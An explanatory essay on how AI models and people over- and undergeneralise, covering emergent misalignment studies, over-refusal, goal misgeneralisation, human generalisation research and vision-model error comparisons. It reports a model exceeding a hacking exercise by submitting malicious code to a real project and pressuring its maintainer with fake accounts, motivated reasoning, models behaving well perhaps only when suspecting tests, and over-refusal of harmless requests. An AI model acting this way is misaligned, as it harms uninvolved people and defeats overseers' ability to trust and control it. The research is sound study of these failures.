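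Similarity and length of training help to predict where misalignment appears and how strong it is, but they don't explain why harmfulness in particular spreads. Other features of the data can spread too. When Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a model with no training as an assistant, it answered every question with code. Something like a persona still seems to be needed to explain why harmfulness spreads, even if that persona depends more on the wording and layout of a prompt than a person's character would.

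The same fine-tuned models also undergeneralise. When Li and colleagues added a few random tokens to the end of a question, which hardly changes its meaning, the average evil score for that question varied by 52 to 74 points, depending on the model. Distance from the training data didn't predict these changes.

### How common it is

The 20% figure depends a good deal on which questions are asked. Schreiber and Goldstein point out that Betley and colleagues picked the eight questions afterwards because the answers were interesting. On 48 questions that Betley's team had fixed in advance, the rate was 6%.

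Small models are probably hard to misalign with insecure code but easier to misalign with other data, which could help explain why two studies seem to disagree about model size. Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned 12 open models on insecure code and found consistent misalignment in only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, which are both very large (671 and 235 billion parameters). Domingues and colleagues used 13 different datasets and found no clear relationship with size, but their largest model had 70 billion parameters, so they tested nothing as large as those two. Their models fine-tuned on insecure code had a misalignment rate of zero on the original eight questions, which fits Schreiber and Goldstein's results for smaller models.

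In Domingues and colleagues' tests, Ministral-3-14B was the most susceptible model and Qwen3.8-27B, which hardly changed, was the least. The researchers suspect Qwen3.8-27B changed so little partly because their fine-tuning left much of its unusual architecture untouched.

Most studies use a language model to judge the answers and count an answer as misaligned if it scores below 30 out of 100. Domingues and colleagues cite a finding by Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) that the misalignment rate can shift substantially when another judge scores the same answers or when the threshold changes. This is unsurprising, since judges agree only moderately. In Li and colleagues' check of 200 replies, GPT-5.4's scores had a correlation of 0.60 with a human's, and Schreiber and Goldstein found the same correlation between two language models' scores.

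Fine-tuning can also make a model less capable, and a mistake from ignorance may look like dishonesty. Domingues and colleagues therefore tested knowledge, mathematics and instruction following separately. Ministral-3-14B lost 6.7 percentage points on these tests, so its misalignment score may partly reflect lost ability. Gemma-3-4B lost almost as much, 5.9 points, but became much less misaligned, so lost ability can't be the whole explanation.

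Their score needs some care too. If a model misbehaves at a rate r before fine-tuning and r′ afterwards, the score is

Δ = (r′ − r) / (1 − r)

which is the increase as a share of the largest increase possible. A rise from 60% to 77% gives 0.17/0.40, or about 0.43, and so does a rise from 0% to 43%. This affects deception most, because the models were already deceptive in 46% to 70% of cases by the benchmark's criteria.

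Domingues and colleagues scored eight kinds of misbehaviour separately, including deception, discrimination and flattery, and found differences that a single rate misses. Among pairs of fine-tuned models with identical rates on the original eight questions, 68% differed by more than 0.20 on at least one kind of misbehaviour. The insecure-code models with a rate of zero had still become more discriminatory, with a score of 0.18.

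### Whether it is an error

The model's conclusion is arguably reasonable. People who give others flawed code without warning them are often careless or malicious, and someone who does it thousands of times almost certainly intends harm.

Suppose that one assistant in a thousand is malicious, that a malicious assistant writes flawed code in 50% of tasks, and that a well-meaning one does so by accident in 5%. Each flawed reply multiplies the odds of malice by ten. The odds start at 1 to 999, are about even after three flawed replies, and reach about 1,000 to 1 after six. If the user has asked for flawed code, both kinds of assistant will supply it, so the odds don't change. This matches the result for the classroom requests.

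The results don't fit this account perfectly. After 6,000 examples there would be no doubt left about the assistant's character, yet GPT-4o gave harmful answers only a fifth of the time. A malicious assistant might hide its malice most of the time, but it's hard to see why a sensible inference about character should weaken by half when the evidence comes in another format, or why a few random tokens should affect it.

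If O is the most likely continuation of the text, a model that correctly infers a malicious author and continues in that voice is right. But the developers wanted an assistant, so if O is what they intended, the model has overgeneralised, however sensible its inference. The training data are partly responsible, since nothing in 6,000 insecure replies shows that the assistant should behave well elsewhere. Supplying that information seems to help. According to Betley and colleagues, other researchers found that misalignment appeared only when at least 75% of the examples were insecure, and that further training on a fairly small number of good examples, even on another subject, reduced it considerably.

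Betley and colleagues write that their findings surprised even researchers in the field. Intelligibberish's *Why Teaching AI One Bad Trick Makes It Broadly Evil* (2026) reports that AI safety experts in a preregistered survey failed to predict the result. This is a second-hand account, and the date of the survey matters because anyone asked after February 2025 could have known the answer.

If the experts did fail, that shows people are poor at forecasting how a model will generalise. A request for code and a remark about boredom seem unrelated to us, and we would hardly have guessed which prompts a network represents similarly. But judging what a model *should* do is different from forecasting what it will do. Experts who didn't expect a model to recommend violence would still have easily recognised that it shouldn't. Their surprise is therefore a reason not to rely on human expectation when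 deciding whether a training method is safe, but it gives us little reason to reject human judgement as the standard for how a model should behave.

### Refusing harmless requests

Caution can also spread too far. Suppose a model refuses to explain how to produce a toxic gas at home, as its developers intended, but also refuses to tell a user which cleaning products never to mix. The two requests share much of their vocabulary, but the second user wants to avoid the gas. Researchers usually call this kind of overgeneralisation **over-refusal**.

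A model's overall refusal rate doesn't show how common over-refusal is. Fine-tuning changed the average refusal rates in Domingues and colleagues' tests by between −6.3 and +3.8 percentage points, but many of their prompts invited harmful answers, so a model should refuse them. Measuring over-refusal requires testing harmless requests that look harmful. Harmful requests should be tested too, because a model that never refused anything would have no over-refusal.

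Over-refusal gives organisations a reason to fine-tune models. Schreiber and Goldstein imagine a defence ministry that fine-tunes a model to reduce excessive refusals and ends up with one that deceives its users. The control groups described above suggest this outcome is less likely, since models trained to comply with harmful requests did not become broadly misaligned. They did comply with harmful requests, however, so the ministry would have replaced excessive refusal with excessive compliance.

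### When a value doesn't reach the task

In July 2026, UK AISI gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise on a simulated network, with internet access. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), in nine of 43 runs the model went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations. In the most serious case, it submitted malicious code to somebody's software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. UK AISI reports that no harm resulted.

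Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the situation in a simulation. The model had been working from a summary of its own progress. The researchers added as many as 16 pieces of information to this summary, all indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise, and then either asked the model about the situation or let it continue.

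With about four additions, the model usually answered that an attack would be harmful and outside the exercise. When the researchers let it continue, it went on attacking in every run, even with all 16 additions. Only an explicit section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" made a large difference, and the model still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

This looks like undergeneralisation of a value. The model condemned the attack when asked about it but carried it out during the task. The facts were the same in both cases, and its trainers presumably wanted it to spare uninvolved people either way. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that the training meant to instil good behaviour may have generalised less well to long, difficult tasks than to direct questions, though they would need to know more about that training to be sure.

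One can also compare two tasks instead of a task and a question. The testers wanted the model to attack the simulated network, not a stranger. It attacked both, so it overgeneralised the permission it had been given. As with the cow detector, the same fault causes both undergeneralisation and overgeneralisation.

Another possibility is that the model learnt what to *answer* about harm without acquiring a value that governs what it does. Some evidence for this is that it mostly obeyed the direct prohibition "DO NOT ATTACK" but didn't act on the facts from which the same prohibition follows. The definitions concern only behaviour, so they can't distinguish a missing value from one that fails to spread, but the remedies might differ.

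Its reasoning may have been at fault too. Mythos 5 often concluded on poor grounds that the maintainer was simulated. For example, it cited a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was an AI, although many human programmers keep such files. Järviniemi and colleagues catalogued 15 kinds of bad argument about whether the maintainer was real, and all of them supported the conclusion that allowed the attack to continue. They call this a form of motivated reasoning. If that is right, supplying more facts won't help much, because the model will explain them away. But their evidence comes largely from the model's written reasoning and answers, which may not reflect what produced its behaviour.

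Several models have this problem. In 100 new simulated scenarios, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32% and Claude Opus 4.8 in 8%. GPT-6 Astra's figure is hard to interpret because in most runs it correctly wrote in its reasoning that the results it was getting were fabricated. Two later Anthropic models, Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5, almost never tried to deliver the code. They also suspected much more often that their alignment was being tested, and Järviniemi and colleagues can't tell how much of the improvement this explains. If the newer models behave well only when they suspect a test, this is undergeneralisation again, since their trainers wanted the same behaviour in real use.

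### When the skill transfers and the aim does not

Researchers described a related failure, **goal misgeneralisation**, before any of these cases. Betley and colleagues explain it as a model pursuing a goal that improves its performance in training but differs from what people intended, citing *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* by Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022).

Suppose developers train a robot to gather chanterelles in woods where the mushrooms grow only under birches. The robot gets a reward for each chanterelle and learns to walk around roots, find birches and pick whatever grows beneath them. The developers then move it to a wood where chanterelles grow under pines. It still walks around roots just as well, but it goes to the birches and picks poisonous fly agarics.

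Both labels apply. Let x be a training wood with the birches and chanterelles on the left, where the robot correctly goes left.

| Wood | Intended, O | Robot, f | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birches and chanterelles on the left (x) | left | left | correct |
| Birches on the left, chanterelles on the right | right | left | overgeneralisation |
| Birches on the right, chanterelles on the left | left | right | undergeneralisation |

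The last two woods are mirror images of each other, so we can't use the label to work out what is wrong with the robot. It is more useful to say that the skill of getting about and picking mushrooms transferred, but the aim of finding chanterelles did not. The robot may never have had that aim, because going to birches earned exactly the same reward during training as looking for chanterelles, just as grass and cows were interchangeable for the cow detector.

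Unlike in the cow detector's case, the robot's competence makes matters worse, because a robot that couldn't cross rough ground would bring home no fly agarics. Testing its skill in unfamiliar woods wouldn't reveal the problem unless the birches and chanterelles were in different places.

Betley and colleagues consider emergent misalignment different, because the harmful answers are scattered over many subjects and don't serve any particular goal. Mythos 5 behaved more like the robot, working skilfully and persistently to complete the task. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that training may have favoured models whose reasoning reaches whatever conclusion lets them finish. If finishing the task and respecting its limits seldom conflicted during training, rewards for finishing would have taught the model little about which to put first.

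## How people generalise, and where they go wrong

So far, models have usually been judged against what a person would answer or what the developers intended. But people also learn from limited examples and make mistakes when they apply what they have learnt. Psychologists have studied these mistakes for decades, and their results describe what a model would have to imitate if human generalisation were the standard.

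### Distance in the mind

Suppose a forager eats an unfamiliar mushroom and stays well. She will probably expect a very similar mushroom to be safe too, and be less sure about one that looks rather different. The psychologist Roger Shepard (1987), in *Toward a Universal Law of Generalization for Psychological Science*, proposed that this willingness to generalise falls off in the same way for all sorts of things. To a good approximation, the probability of carrying a response over from one thing to another is

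g(d) = e^(−d/k)

where d is the distance between the two things in "psychological space" and k determines how quickly generalisation falls off. With k = 1, the probability is 37% at a distance of 1, 14% at 2 and 5% at 3.

To construct a psychological space, researchers measure how readily people generalise between every pair of items in a set, or ask them how similar the items are. A procedure called multidimensional scaling then represents the items as points, which lie closer together when people generalise between the items more readily. The procedure assumes that generalisation decreases with distance, but not that the decrease is exponential.

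Psychological distance can differ a good deal from physical distance. Red and violet light are at opposite ends of the visible spectrum, but people generalise more between them than between either colour and green. *Perceptual-cognitive universals as reflections of the world* (Shepard, 1994) therefore represents the colours as points on a circle. Similarly, two notes an octave apart sound more alike than one would expect from their frequencies.

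Shepard and Kannappan summarise the reasoning behind the law in *Connectionist Implementation of a Theory of Generalization*. The mushroom the forager ate belongs to a kind that occupies some region of psychological space, but she doesn't know where that region begins or ends. If mushrooms differ only in cap width and the region is a stretch of length s, the chance that it also includes a mushroom at distance d is 1 − d/s, or zero if d is greater than s. She doesn't know s, so she has to average over the possible lengths. If lengths of 2, 4 and 8 cm are equally likely, the chance is 42% at a distance of 2 cm, 17% at 4 cm and 8% at 6 cm. The curve falls steeply and then flattens, because only the larger regions extend far from the first mushroom. Shepard showed that any reasonable assumption about the sizes gives a roughly exponential curve, and that the assumption expressing the least prior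 knowledge gives an exactly exponential one.

On this account, people generalise when they decide that two things are probably of the same kind, even though they can tell them apart. A forager who eats a poisonous lookalike has overgeneralised, but she may have reasoned as well as her evidence allowed.

Most of the early evidence came from small sets of simple items such as colours, shapes and speech sounds. *The Universal Law of Generalization Holds for Naturalistic Stimuli* (Marjieh, Jacoby and colleagues, 2023) tested the law on photographs of animals, fruits and vegetables, with 120 pictures of each. The researchers asked 2,406 people in the United States questions such as how likely one pictured animal was to have a certain enzyme if another had it. The enzyme was fictitious, so nobody could answer from knowledge. The researchers collected 390,819 judgements and also analysed 214,200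 existing similarity ratings. An exponential curve fitted better than a straight line in every case. A quadratic curve fitted almost as well as the exponential, so the results support the general shape of the curve more strongly than the exact formula.

Distance explained 85% of the variation in how similar people found the animals, but only 20% of the variation in how they generalised between vegetables. Much of the unexplained variation in the vegetable judgements was noise. When Marjieh and colleagues randomly split those judgements into two halves, the correlation between the halves was only 0.19. Each question had only about nine answers, so anyone using such judgements as O would need to ask many more people.

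Shepard thinks evolution shaped psychological space so that the kinds of thing that matter to an animal form compact regions. An animal whose space was stretched or squashed in some direction would generalise "too much or too little" along it. If he is right, distances in human psychological space should be a better guide to generalising about fruit and predators than about things our ancestors never had to tell apart.

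### The number game

Shepard's original theory covers generalisation from a single example. Tenenbaum extended it to several examples in *Rules and Similarity in Concept Learning*, and he and Thomas Griffiths later developed it further. The extended theory explains how people can narrow down a concept without seeing any counterexamples.

Tenenbaum had eight people play a game in which a computer program accepts some of the whole numbers up to 100 according to a simple concept. The players saw one or more randomly chosen numbers that the program accepts, and rated how likely it was to accept others. When they saw only 16, they were unsure, rating 8 a little higher than 6 or 9, and 17 higher than 87. When they saw 16, 8, 2 and 64, they rated the other powers of two close to certain and everything else close to impossible, even though "even numbers" also fits all four examples.

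In Tenenbaum's theory, the player weighs each possible concept h by Bayes' rule:

probability of h given the examples ∝ (prior probability of h) × (1/|h|)ⁿ

Here |h| is how many numbers the concept includes and n is the number of examples. Concepts that exclude any of the examples get a probability of zero. The factor (1/|h|)ⁿ is the chance of drawing exactly these examples at random from the concept, so it favours small concepts, more strongly with each new example.

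There are 50 even numbers up to 100 and six powers of two, excluding 1. If the two concepts are equally plausible beforehand, 16 alone favours "powers of two" by 50/6, or about 8 to 1. Four examples favour it by (50/6)⁴, or about 4,800 to 1. Nobody has told the player that the program rejects 10 or 38, but if it accepted all even numbers, four random examples would be very unlikely to all be powers of two.

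The same calculation would favour some absurd concepts if all concepts were equally plausible beforehand. "Powers of two except 4 and 32" includes four numbers rather than six, so the examples favour it over "powers of two" by (6/4)⁴, or about 5 to 1. People reject it because they find it implausible from the start, and Tenenbaum leaves such concepts out of his model. What people conclude from examples therefore depends on which concepts already seem natural to them.

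The probability that the program accepts a new number is the sum of the probabilities of all the concepts that include it. After 16 alone, many concepts are possible, including square numbers, multiples of four and ranges such as "10 to 20", so the predictions are cautious. Even four examples can leave several concepts plausible. No simple mathematical rule fits 16, 23, 19 and 20, and these examples favour the range 16 to 23 over 15 to 24 by only (10/8)⁴, or about 2.4 to 1. Players' ratings accordingly fell gradually outside the range of the examples, dropping below 50% two or three numbers beyond it.

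The model accounted for 91% of the variation in the players' ratings. A version that only measured similarity accounted for 74%, and one that always chose the smallest fitting concept accounted for 47%. The experiment had only eight players, but Tenenbaum found the same pattern when people learnt words. People saw toys labelled with an invented word such as "blicket" and picked out other blickets from 24 objects. After seeing one Dalmatian, they chose objects based on similarity. After seeing three, they mostly restricted the word to Dalmatians.

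This narrowing is only justified if the examples are a random sample of the concept. Suppose an expert picks four mushrooms at random from all those she considers edible, and all four are chanterelles. A learner may reasonably suspect that she considers only chanterelles edible. But if the learner picks four mushrooms in a garden where only chanterelles grow, and the expert says each one is edible, this is no evidence that other species are inedible. A learner who treats these four as a random sample of edible mushrooms will undergeneralise and reject other edible species.

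### Rules, examples and practice

Thalmann and Schulz distinguish three ways in which people generalise. People apply simple rules, such as "anyone with a small nose belongs to family A". They also compare new cases with ones they remember, and may judge that a face belongs to a family because it resembles several of its members. Finally, they apply abstract rules about how things are arranged, regardless of what the things are. In one study Thalmann and Schulz cite, seven-month-old babies heard syllables in the pattern ABA, where the first and last syllables are the same, and then recognised the pattern in new syllables. In another, adults learnt to recognise when three bars were in order of length, and then applied the rule to the brightness of circles.

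Tenenbaum regards rules and similarity as two ends of one scale, and his players moved from similarity towards rules as they saw more examples. The studies of category learning in Thalmann and Schulz's review found that people tend to start with a simple rule and slowly shift to similarity. These findings are compatible because Tenenbaum's players saw new members of a concept, which ruled out alternatives, while people in the other studies saw the same items repeatedly and could remember them individually.

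Practice also makes people's mental representations more precise, so two items seem less alike. In terms of Shepard's law, the distance between them grows. If two mushroom species are 1 unit apart for a beginner and 3 units apart for an expert, then with k = 1 the probability of generalising from one to the other falls from 37% to 5%. Shepard and Kannappan produced a similar effect in a simulated network. After repeatedly learning categories with the same boundary, the network generalised less across that boundary when it learnt something new.

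People first have to work out which features matter, which Thalmann and Schulz treat as a separate stage of learning. Small changes in the instructions or in how an experimenter presents the items can alter what people think a task is about. Language models are similarly sensitive to the wording of a prompt, though a changed idea of the task doesn't always lead to a wrong answer. People also find it hard to stop attending to a feature that used to matter. A forager who has learnt to judge mushrooms by colour may keep doing so in a region where only the gills distinguish the poisonous species.

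### Where simple rules mislead people

People often prefer a simple rule even when it doesn't fit. In a 2014 experiment by Vermaercke and colleagues, which Thalmann and Schulz describe, people and rats learnt to sort items into two categories. In one version of the task, a single feature decided the category, while the other required combining two features. With enough training, people and rats learnt both versions equally well. On new items, the rats did about as well as before in both versions, but people did substantially worse when they had to combine features. The rats apparently compared new items with familiar ones, which works whether or not a simple rule exists. In another study with a similar task, about a third of the participants relied on a simple rule although it clearly didn't match the categories.

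Suppose a mushroom is poisonous if its cap width and stem height add up to more than 15 cm, but someone has learnt the rule that mushrooms with caps wider than 8 cm are poisonous.

| Mushroom | Reference, O | Person, f | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 cm cap, 4 cm stem (x) | edible | edible | correct |
| 10 cm cap, 4 cm stem | edible | poisonous | undergeneralisation |
| 7 cm cap, 11 cm stem | poisonous | edible | overgeneralisation |

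As with the cow detector that relied on grass, one unsuitable rule produces both errors.

People also simplify numerical relationships. They learn straight-line relationships faster than curved ones, and often approximate a curve by a straight line. Suppose the severity of poisoning is the square of the dose, and someone has seen doses of 1 to 5, with severities of 1, 4, 9, 16 and 25. The best-fitting straight line, 6 × dose − 7, is never off by more than 2 within that range, but at a dose of 10 it predicts a severity of 53 instead of 100. Ignoring the increase in slope makes little difference at the doses the person has seen, so they would not have learned how much it matters at higher ones.

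Skills can also fail to transfer. Many studies have found that people who improve greatly at a memory exercise get no better at very similar exercises they haven't practised. Psychologists had expected them to improve, because people who do well on one memory task tend to do well on others and on tests of reasoning. Thalmann and Schulz suggest that people transfer their knowledge of the material, not the mental process. Someone who has learnt to read music for the flute can read the same notes at the piano, and someone who remembers the letters F, B, I as a unit can use that unit in any memory task where those letters appear together.

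This failure is undergeneralisation only if the training taught people a method that would also work on the second exercise. They may have just become familiar with the details of the first exercise, and so learned nothing they could apply to the second.

### Children's words

Children's early speech shows both undergeneralisation and overgeneralisation when compared with adult usage. A child who has learnt that the past tense ends in "-ed" may overgeneralise the rule to irregular verbs and say "goed" or "comed", often after months of using "went" and "came" correctly. Gary Marcus and colleagues (1992), in *Overregularization in Language Acquisition*, studied the speech of 83 children and found such errors in only about 2.5% of irregular past-tense forms. But the rate varies a great deal between children. It was 3.6% for Adam, 7.9% for Sarah and 24% for Abe, three children whose speech researchers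 followed for years.

Marcus and colleagues think that children store "went" in memory and fall back on the "-ed" rule when they fail to recall it. Michael Maratsos objected that children often use both forms of a verb in the same stretch of speech, which would be odd if remembering the right form blocked the rule. He argued that the two forms compete until the child has heard the correct one often enough. Abe is a difficult case for Marcus's explanation because Maratsos considered him unusually good at learning words, so he should have had less trouble recalling them.

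Children also apply words too widely, calling horses and other four-legged animals "dog", for example, or the moon a "ball". By some estimates, they occasionally misuse up to a third of their first fifty words. Some of these mistakes may not reflect what the child believes, because a child who can't recall "horse" may say "dog" as the nearest available word. Asking her to point to the dog in a picture of a dog and a horse would help to show whether she thinks horses are dogs.

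The opposite mistake is to use a word too narrowly. A child may call only roses "flowers", or say "duck" only while knocking a toy duck off the edge of the bath. Researchers have usually thought this mistake less common, but it is also easier to miss. A parent notices when a child calls a horse a dog, but may not notice when she doesn't call a tulip a flower. Parents may contribute to this mistake. In one study, mothers used general words such as "food" much less often for atypical examples, and their children didn't apply the words to those examples either.

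Parents often correct a wrong noun, but they rarely correct grammar systematically. So how do children stop saying things like "Tom laughed me"? Children who have heard "Dad boiled the water" and "the water boiled" may assume that "laugh" works the same way. One explanation, called entrenchment, is that every ordinary use of "laugh" counts as evidence against the unusual one, which resembles the reasoning in the number game. In the transcripts of children's conversations used in *Disentangling Statistical Preemption from Entrenchment in Language Models' Avoidance of Overgeneralization*, "laugh" occurs as a verb 1,781 times. If 1% of its uses normally took the form "Tom laughed me", the chance of never hearing one in 1,781 independent uses would be about 1 in 60 million.

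Another explanation, preemption, is that sentences such as "Tom made me laugh" give a child especially strong evidence against "Tom laughed me", because the speaker could have said that but chose not to. The two explanations are hard to separate in children, because a child who hears more sentences of this kind also hears the verb more often, and nobody has a full record of what any child has heard.

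The researchers therefore trained small language models on the transcripts, which contain about 26 million words. For each of six verbs, they removed sentences like "made me laugh" from one copy of the data and the same number of other sentences with that verb from another. If preemption were happening, models trained without the "made me laugh" sentences should have found sentences like "Tom laughed me" more likely than the other models did. For most of the verbs, they found them less likely. The models seem to have learnt that the two forms go together, presumably from verbs like "boil" that allow both. Removing such sentences for all verbs at once had a weak effect in the predicted direction.

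This is poor evidence against preemption in children. A child usually sees what is happening when someone speaks and can work out what else the speaker might have said, whereas the models had only the words. The manipulation was also small for some verbs, with just 15 relevant sentences for "smile". The experiment doesn't show that entrenchment is right either, because it only tested whether one type of sentence had a special effect.

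### Statements about groups

Adults overgeneralise too, and the way they talk about groups makes this easier. A generic statement, such as "ducks lay eggs", is a claim about a group that doesn't specify how many members it applies to. People accept that statement even though male ducks don't lay eggs, but they reject the earlier example, "Canadians are right-handed". So the share of the group that has the property doesn't decide whether people accept a generic.

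Cimpian, Brandone and Gelman (2010), in *Generic Statements Require Little Evidence for Acceptance but Have Powerful Implications*, used invented animals to test how people judge and interpret generic statements. When participants learnt what percentage of "lorches" had purple feathers, they often accepted "Lorches have purple feathers" even when only 10% or 30% did. But when they read the statement without a percentage, they took it to mean that nearly all lorches had them. They were also more likely to accept generic statements about dangerous or distinctive properties.

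A claim can therefore become broader as people pass it on, even if everyone is sincere. Suppose someone who knows that 30% of lorches have purple feathers says "lorches have purple feathers". A listener who then expects every lorch to have them will be wrong about 70% of lorches. The experiment used imaginary animals, but the researchers suggest that the same process contributes to stereotypes. If it does, generalisations about alarming traits should spread especially easily, because people need less evidence to accept them.

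Unrepresentative examples can have a similar effect. Someone who knows a group mainly from crime reports has seen many examples, but like the chanterelles in the garden, they are not a random sample. If he treats them as one, each new report makes him more confident in a false conclusion. Like the essay-marking model, he may then make both errors when judging individual members of the group.

Anyone who uses human generalisation as O for a model therefore has to specify whose judgements count and under what conditions people make them. A toddler and her parents disagree about what counts as a dog, a beginner relies on a simple rule where an experienced person remembers individual cases, and the same adult expects different things of lorches after hearing a percentage than after hearing a generic statement.

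## Comparing models with people experimentally

Researchers who compare models with people in the laboratory settle such questions in advance by giving both the same pictures and the same list of possible answers. In these experiments, the reference O is usually the true label, such as the name of the animal in a photograph that the researchers have distorted, rather than the person's answer. The person is a second f, who can be wrong just as the model can.

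### Distorted pictures

*Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks* (Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues, 2018) introduced a method that much of the later work followed. People saw a photograph for a fifth of a second, then a pattern of noise meant to stop their brains from processing the photograph further. They then clicked on one of 16 categories, such as dog, car or bottle. Three well-known networks did the same task. These networks had learnt the 1,000 finer classes of ImageNet, so the researchers added up a network's confidence in all the dog breeds, for example, to get its confidence in "dog".

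The researchers distorted the photographs in twelve ways, including blur, rotation, low contrast and noise, most of them at several strengths. They collected 82,880 human answers. People and networks did about equally well when only the colours changed. People did better on every other distortion, by a small margin for low contrast and a larger one for blur, rotation and noise.

The networks also showed odd biases towards particular categories. With strong noise, ResNet-152 answered "bottle" for almost every picture. Calling a noisy dog a bottle is undergeneralisation if the network recognises the dog in a clean photograph, and the same error is also overgeneralisation if the network correctly labels noisy bottles.

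The researchers then trained new networks on distorted pictures. These networks beat people on the distortion they had trained on, but the training barely helped with other distortions. A network trained on salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels black or white, did no better than chance (1 in 16) on uniform noise, which changes each pixel's brightness by a random amount. The two kinds of noise look much alike to us. People hadn't practised on these exact distortions either, although they had presumably seen rain, fog and dirty windows.

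By 2021 the gap in accuracy had mostly closed. In *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision*, Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues (2021) tested 52 models on 17 sets of altered pictures and compared the results with 85,120 answers from 90 people. The best models matched or beat people on most of the sets. One of them, a vision transformer trained on 14 million images, was on average more accurate than people.

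More training data helped more than better designs did. Some of the models had trained on hundreds of millions of images, so they may have improved partly because they had already seen more of the distortions. Adversarial training protects a model against small changes designed to fool it, but the more strongly a model had trained in this way, the more ordinary distortions harmed it, and rotating an image by 90 degrees cut accuracy by 50%.

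### Equal accuracy, different mistakes

Two observers can both be right 90% of the time and fail on entirely different pictures. If a model misses the blurred dogs and a person misses the noisy cars, they have generalised differently, even though their accuracy may be the same. Counting how often they agree doesn't help much either, because observers who are usually right usually agree. Two observers with 95% accuracy will both be right on at least 90% of the pictures, even if they never miss the same one.

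**Error consistency** corrects for this. It measures how far two observers fail on the same items, beyond what their accuracies alone predict:

error consistency = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Two observers agree on an item when both are right or both are wrong. If their accuracies are p and q and their mistakes are independent, the expected agreement is pq + (1 − p)(1 − q). For two observers at 90% accuracy, that is 0.81 + 0.01, or 82%. If they actually agree on 91% of the items, their error consistency is (0.91 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82) = 0.5. A score of 0 means they agree no more than chance would produce, and 1 means they fail on exactly the same items.

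If two observers each miss 20 of 200 pictures, they would have about 2 misses in common by chance, and could have at most 20. Agreement on 91% of the pictures means that they share 11 misses, halfway between 2 and 20.

The name "error consistency" is slightly misleading, since the calculation also uses the items that both observers get right. In *Beyond accuracy*, Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020) defend the name by arguing that accurate observers reveal most about their strategies when they fail. Relying on these few failures also makes the measure noisy. Two of the sets from 2021 contain only 160 pictures each. If a person and a model each miss 8 of them, one more or one fewer shared mistake changes the score by about 0.13.

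By this measure the 2021 models were still quite unlike people. Most of them made similar mistakes, even when trained in very different ways, but these differed from the mistakes people made. More training data often brought models closer to people, though not on every test set.

### Difficulty on a human scale

A model may resemble people on mildly blurred pictures but not on severely blurred ones, so it matters how researchers group the distortions. Different types of distortion have no common scale for severity, so a given amount of blur can't be ranked against a given amount of noise. Hendrycks and Dietterich dealt with this by using AlexNet's errors as a baseline, which makes the scale depend on the peculiarities of one old network.

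Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, used people's accuracy instead. They converted each accuracy a to a logit, ln(a/(1 − a)), and scored each distortion by

(mean logit with the distortion − mean logit without it) / (standard deviation without it)

Without distortion, the mean logit was 2.14, or about 89% accuracy, and the standard deviation was 0.28. A distortion that reduced people's accuracy to 70%, a logit of 0.85, would therefore score about −4.6, whether it was blur or noise.

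The scores fell into four groups: pictures about as easy as undistorted ones, near distortions, far distortions and extreme distortions. Xu and colleagues left the extreme group out of the comparison with models because people were only guessing, and guesses are not evidence of how anyone recognises objects.

They compared 31 models with people, using error consistency and a second measure based on whether two observers choose the same wrong answer on items they both get wrong. Vision-language models were the most consistently human-like. Of the other two types, convolutional networks were closer to people under near distortions, and vision transformers were closer under far ones, where they were about as close as the vision-language models. (The paper's introduction swaps these two model types, but its results and discussion are clear.) Under severe blur or noise, the convolutional networks'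 error consistency with people was close to zero.

Overall, no model agreed with people nearly as much as people agreed with each other. Several came close on the second measure under near distortions, so some pictures seem to mislead people and models in the same way.

The ranking of the three types doesn't show that design caused the differences. All the convolutional networks were trained on the standard ImageNet pictures, while many of the vision-language models were trained on far larger collections with captions. Xu and colleagues say they can't tell how much the training contributed. The human baseline also comes from only four people for each distortion at each strength. And the vision-language models were early ones such as CLIP and BLIP, so the results may not hold for the assistants people use now.

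Under near distortions, people also tended to fail on the same pictures and often gave the same wrong answer, but under far distortions their mistakes varied more from person to person. If we used human answers as O, they would therefore give a fairly definite standard for a slightly blurred picture and a much vaguer one for a badly blurred picture.

### How the mistakes are spread

Error consistency doesn't measure which categories an observer confuses. Caglar, Mediano and Lin (2026) reanalysed the 2018 data to find out, in *Directional Confusions Reveal Divergent Inductive Biases Through Rate-Distortion Geometry*. If people call 10% of dogs "bear" but only 4% of bears "dog", for example, the confusion is lopsided by 6 percentage points. The 16 categories form 120 pairs like dog and bear.

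On average, people's confusions were lopsided in 71% of the pairs and the networks' in 54%. But where confusions were lopsided, the difference averaged about 4 points for people and 14 for networks. People's mistakes were thus spread thinly over many pairs, while the networks' were concentrated in a few categories, as with the bottles. Training on noise made the networks' differences small but didn't spread them out. Even the models with the most human-like error consistency, such as CLIP, didn't show the human pattern.

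The 71% figure for people may be a little high, because the researchers pooled the answers of several observers, and more answers produce more small differences. Single observers had lopsided confusions in fewer pairs. The size of the differences is better evidence, because every observer's average difference was far below that of the ordinary networks.

In *Same Compression Principle, Different Geometry*, Caglar, Mediano and Lin (2026) used the rate-distortion curve from information theory to study how people and 18 networks lose accuracy as picture quality falls. The rate is the amount of information that an observer's answers carry about the pictures. With 16 equally common categories, perfect answers carry log₂ 16 = 4 bits each, and an observer who always answers "bottle" conveys no information. The distortion is the average penalty for the observer's mistakes, with some confusions penalised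 more than others. The curve R(D) gives the lowest rate at which distortion can stay at or below D.

The curve is gentle and even when an observer's performance declines gradually, and bends sharply when performance holds up for a while and then collapses. People's curves were smooth. Most types of network had steeper curves that bent more sharply, even at similar accuracy. This was true of CLIP, which was about as accurate as people.

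Vision transformers were the only type whose curves bent no more than people's. Yet their confusions were also the furthest from the exponential decay of Shepard's law, which people's confusions followed closely. A model can therefore resemble people on one measure and differ from them unusually strongly on another. The curves also warrant some caution because the researchers infer the costs from the mistakes, and they acknowledge in the companion paper that different costs might explain the same mistakes.

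### Everyday scenes

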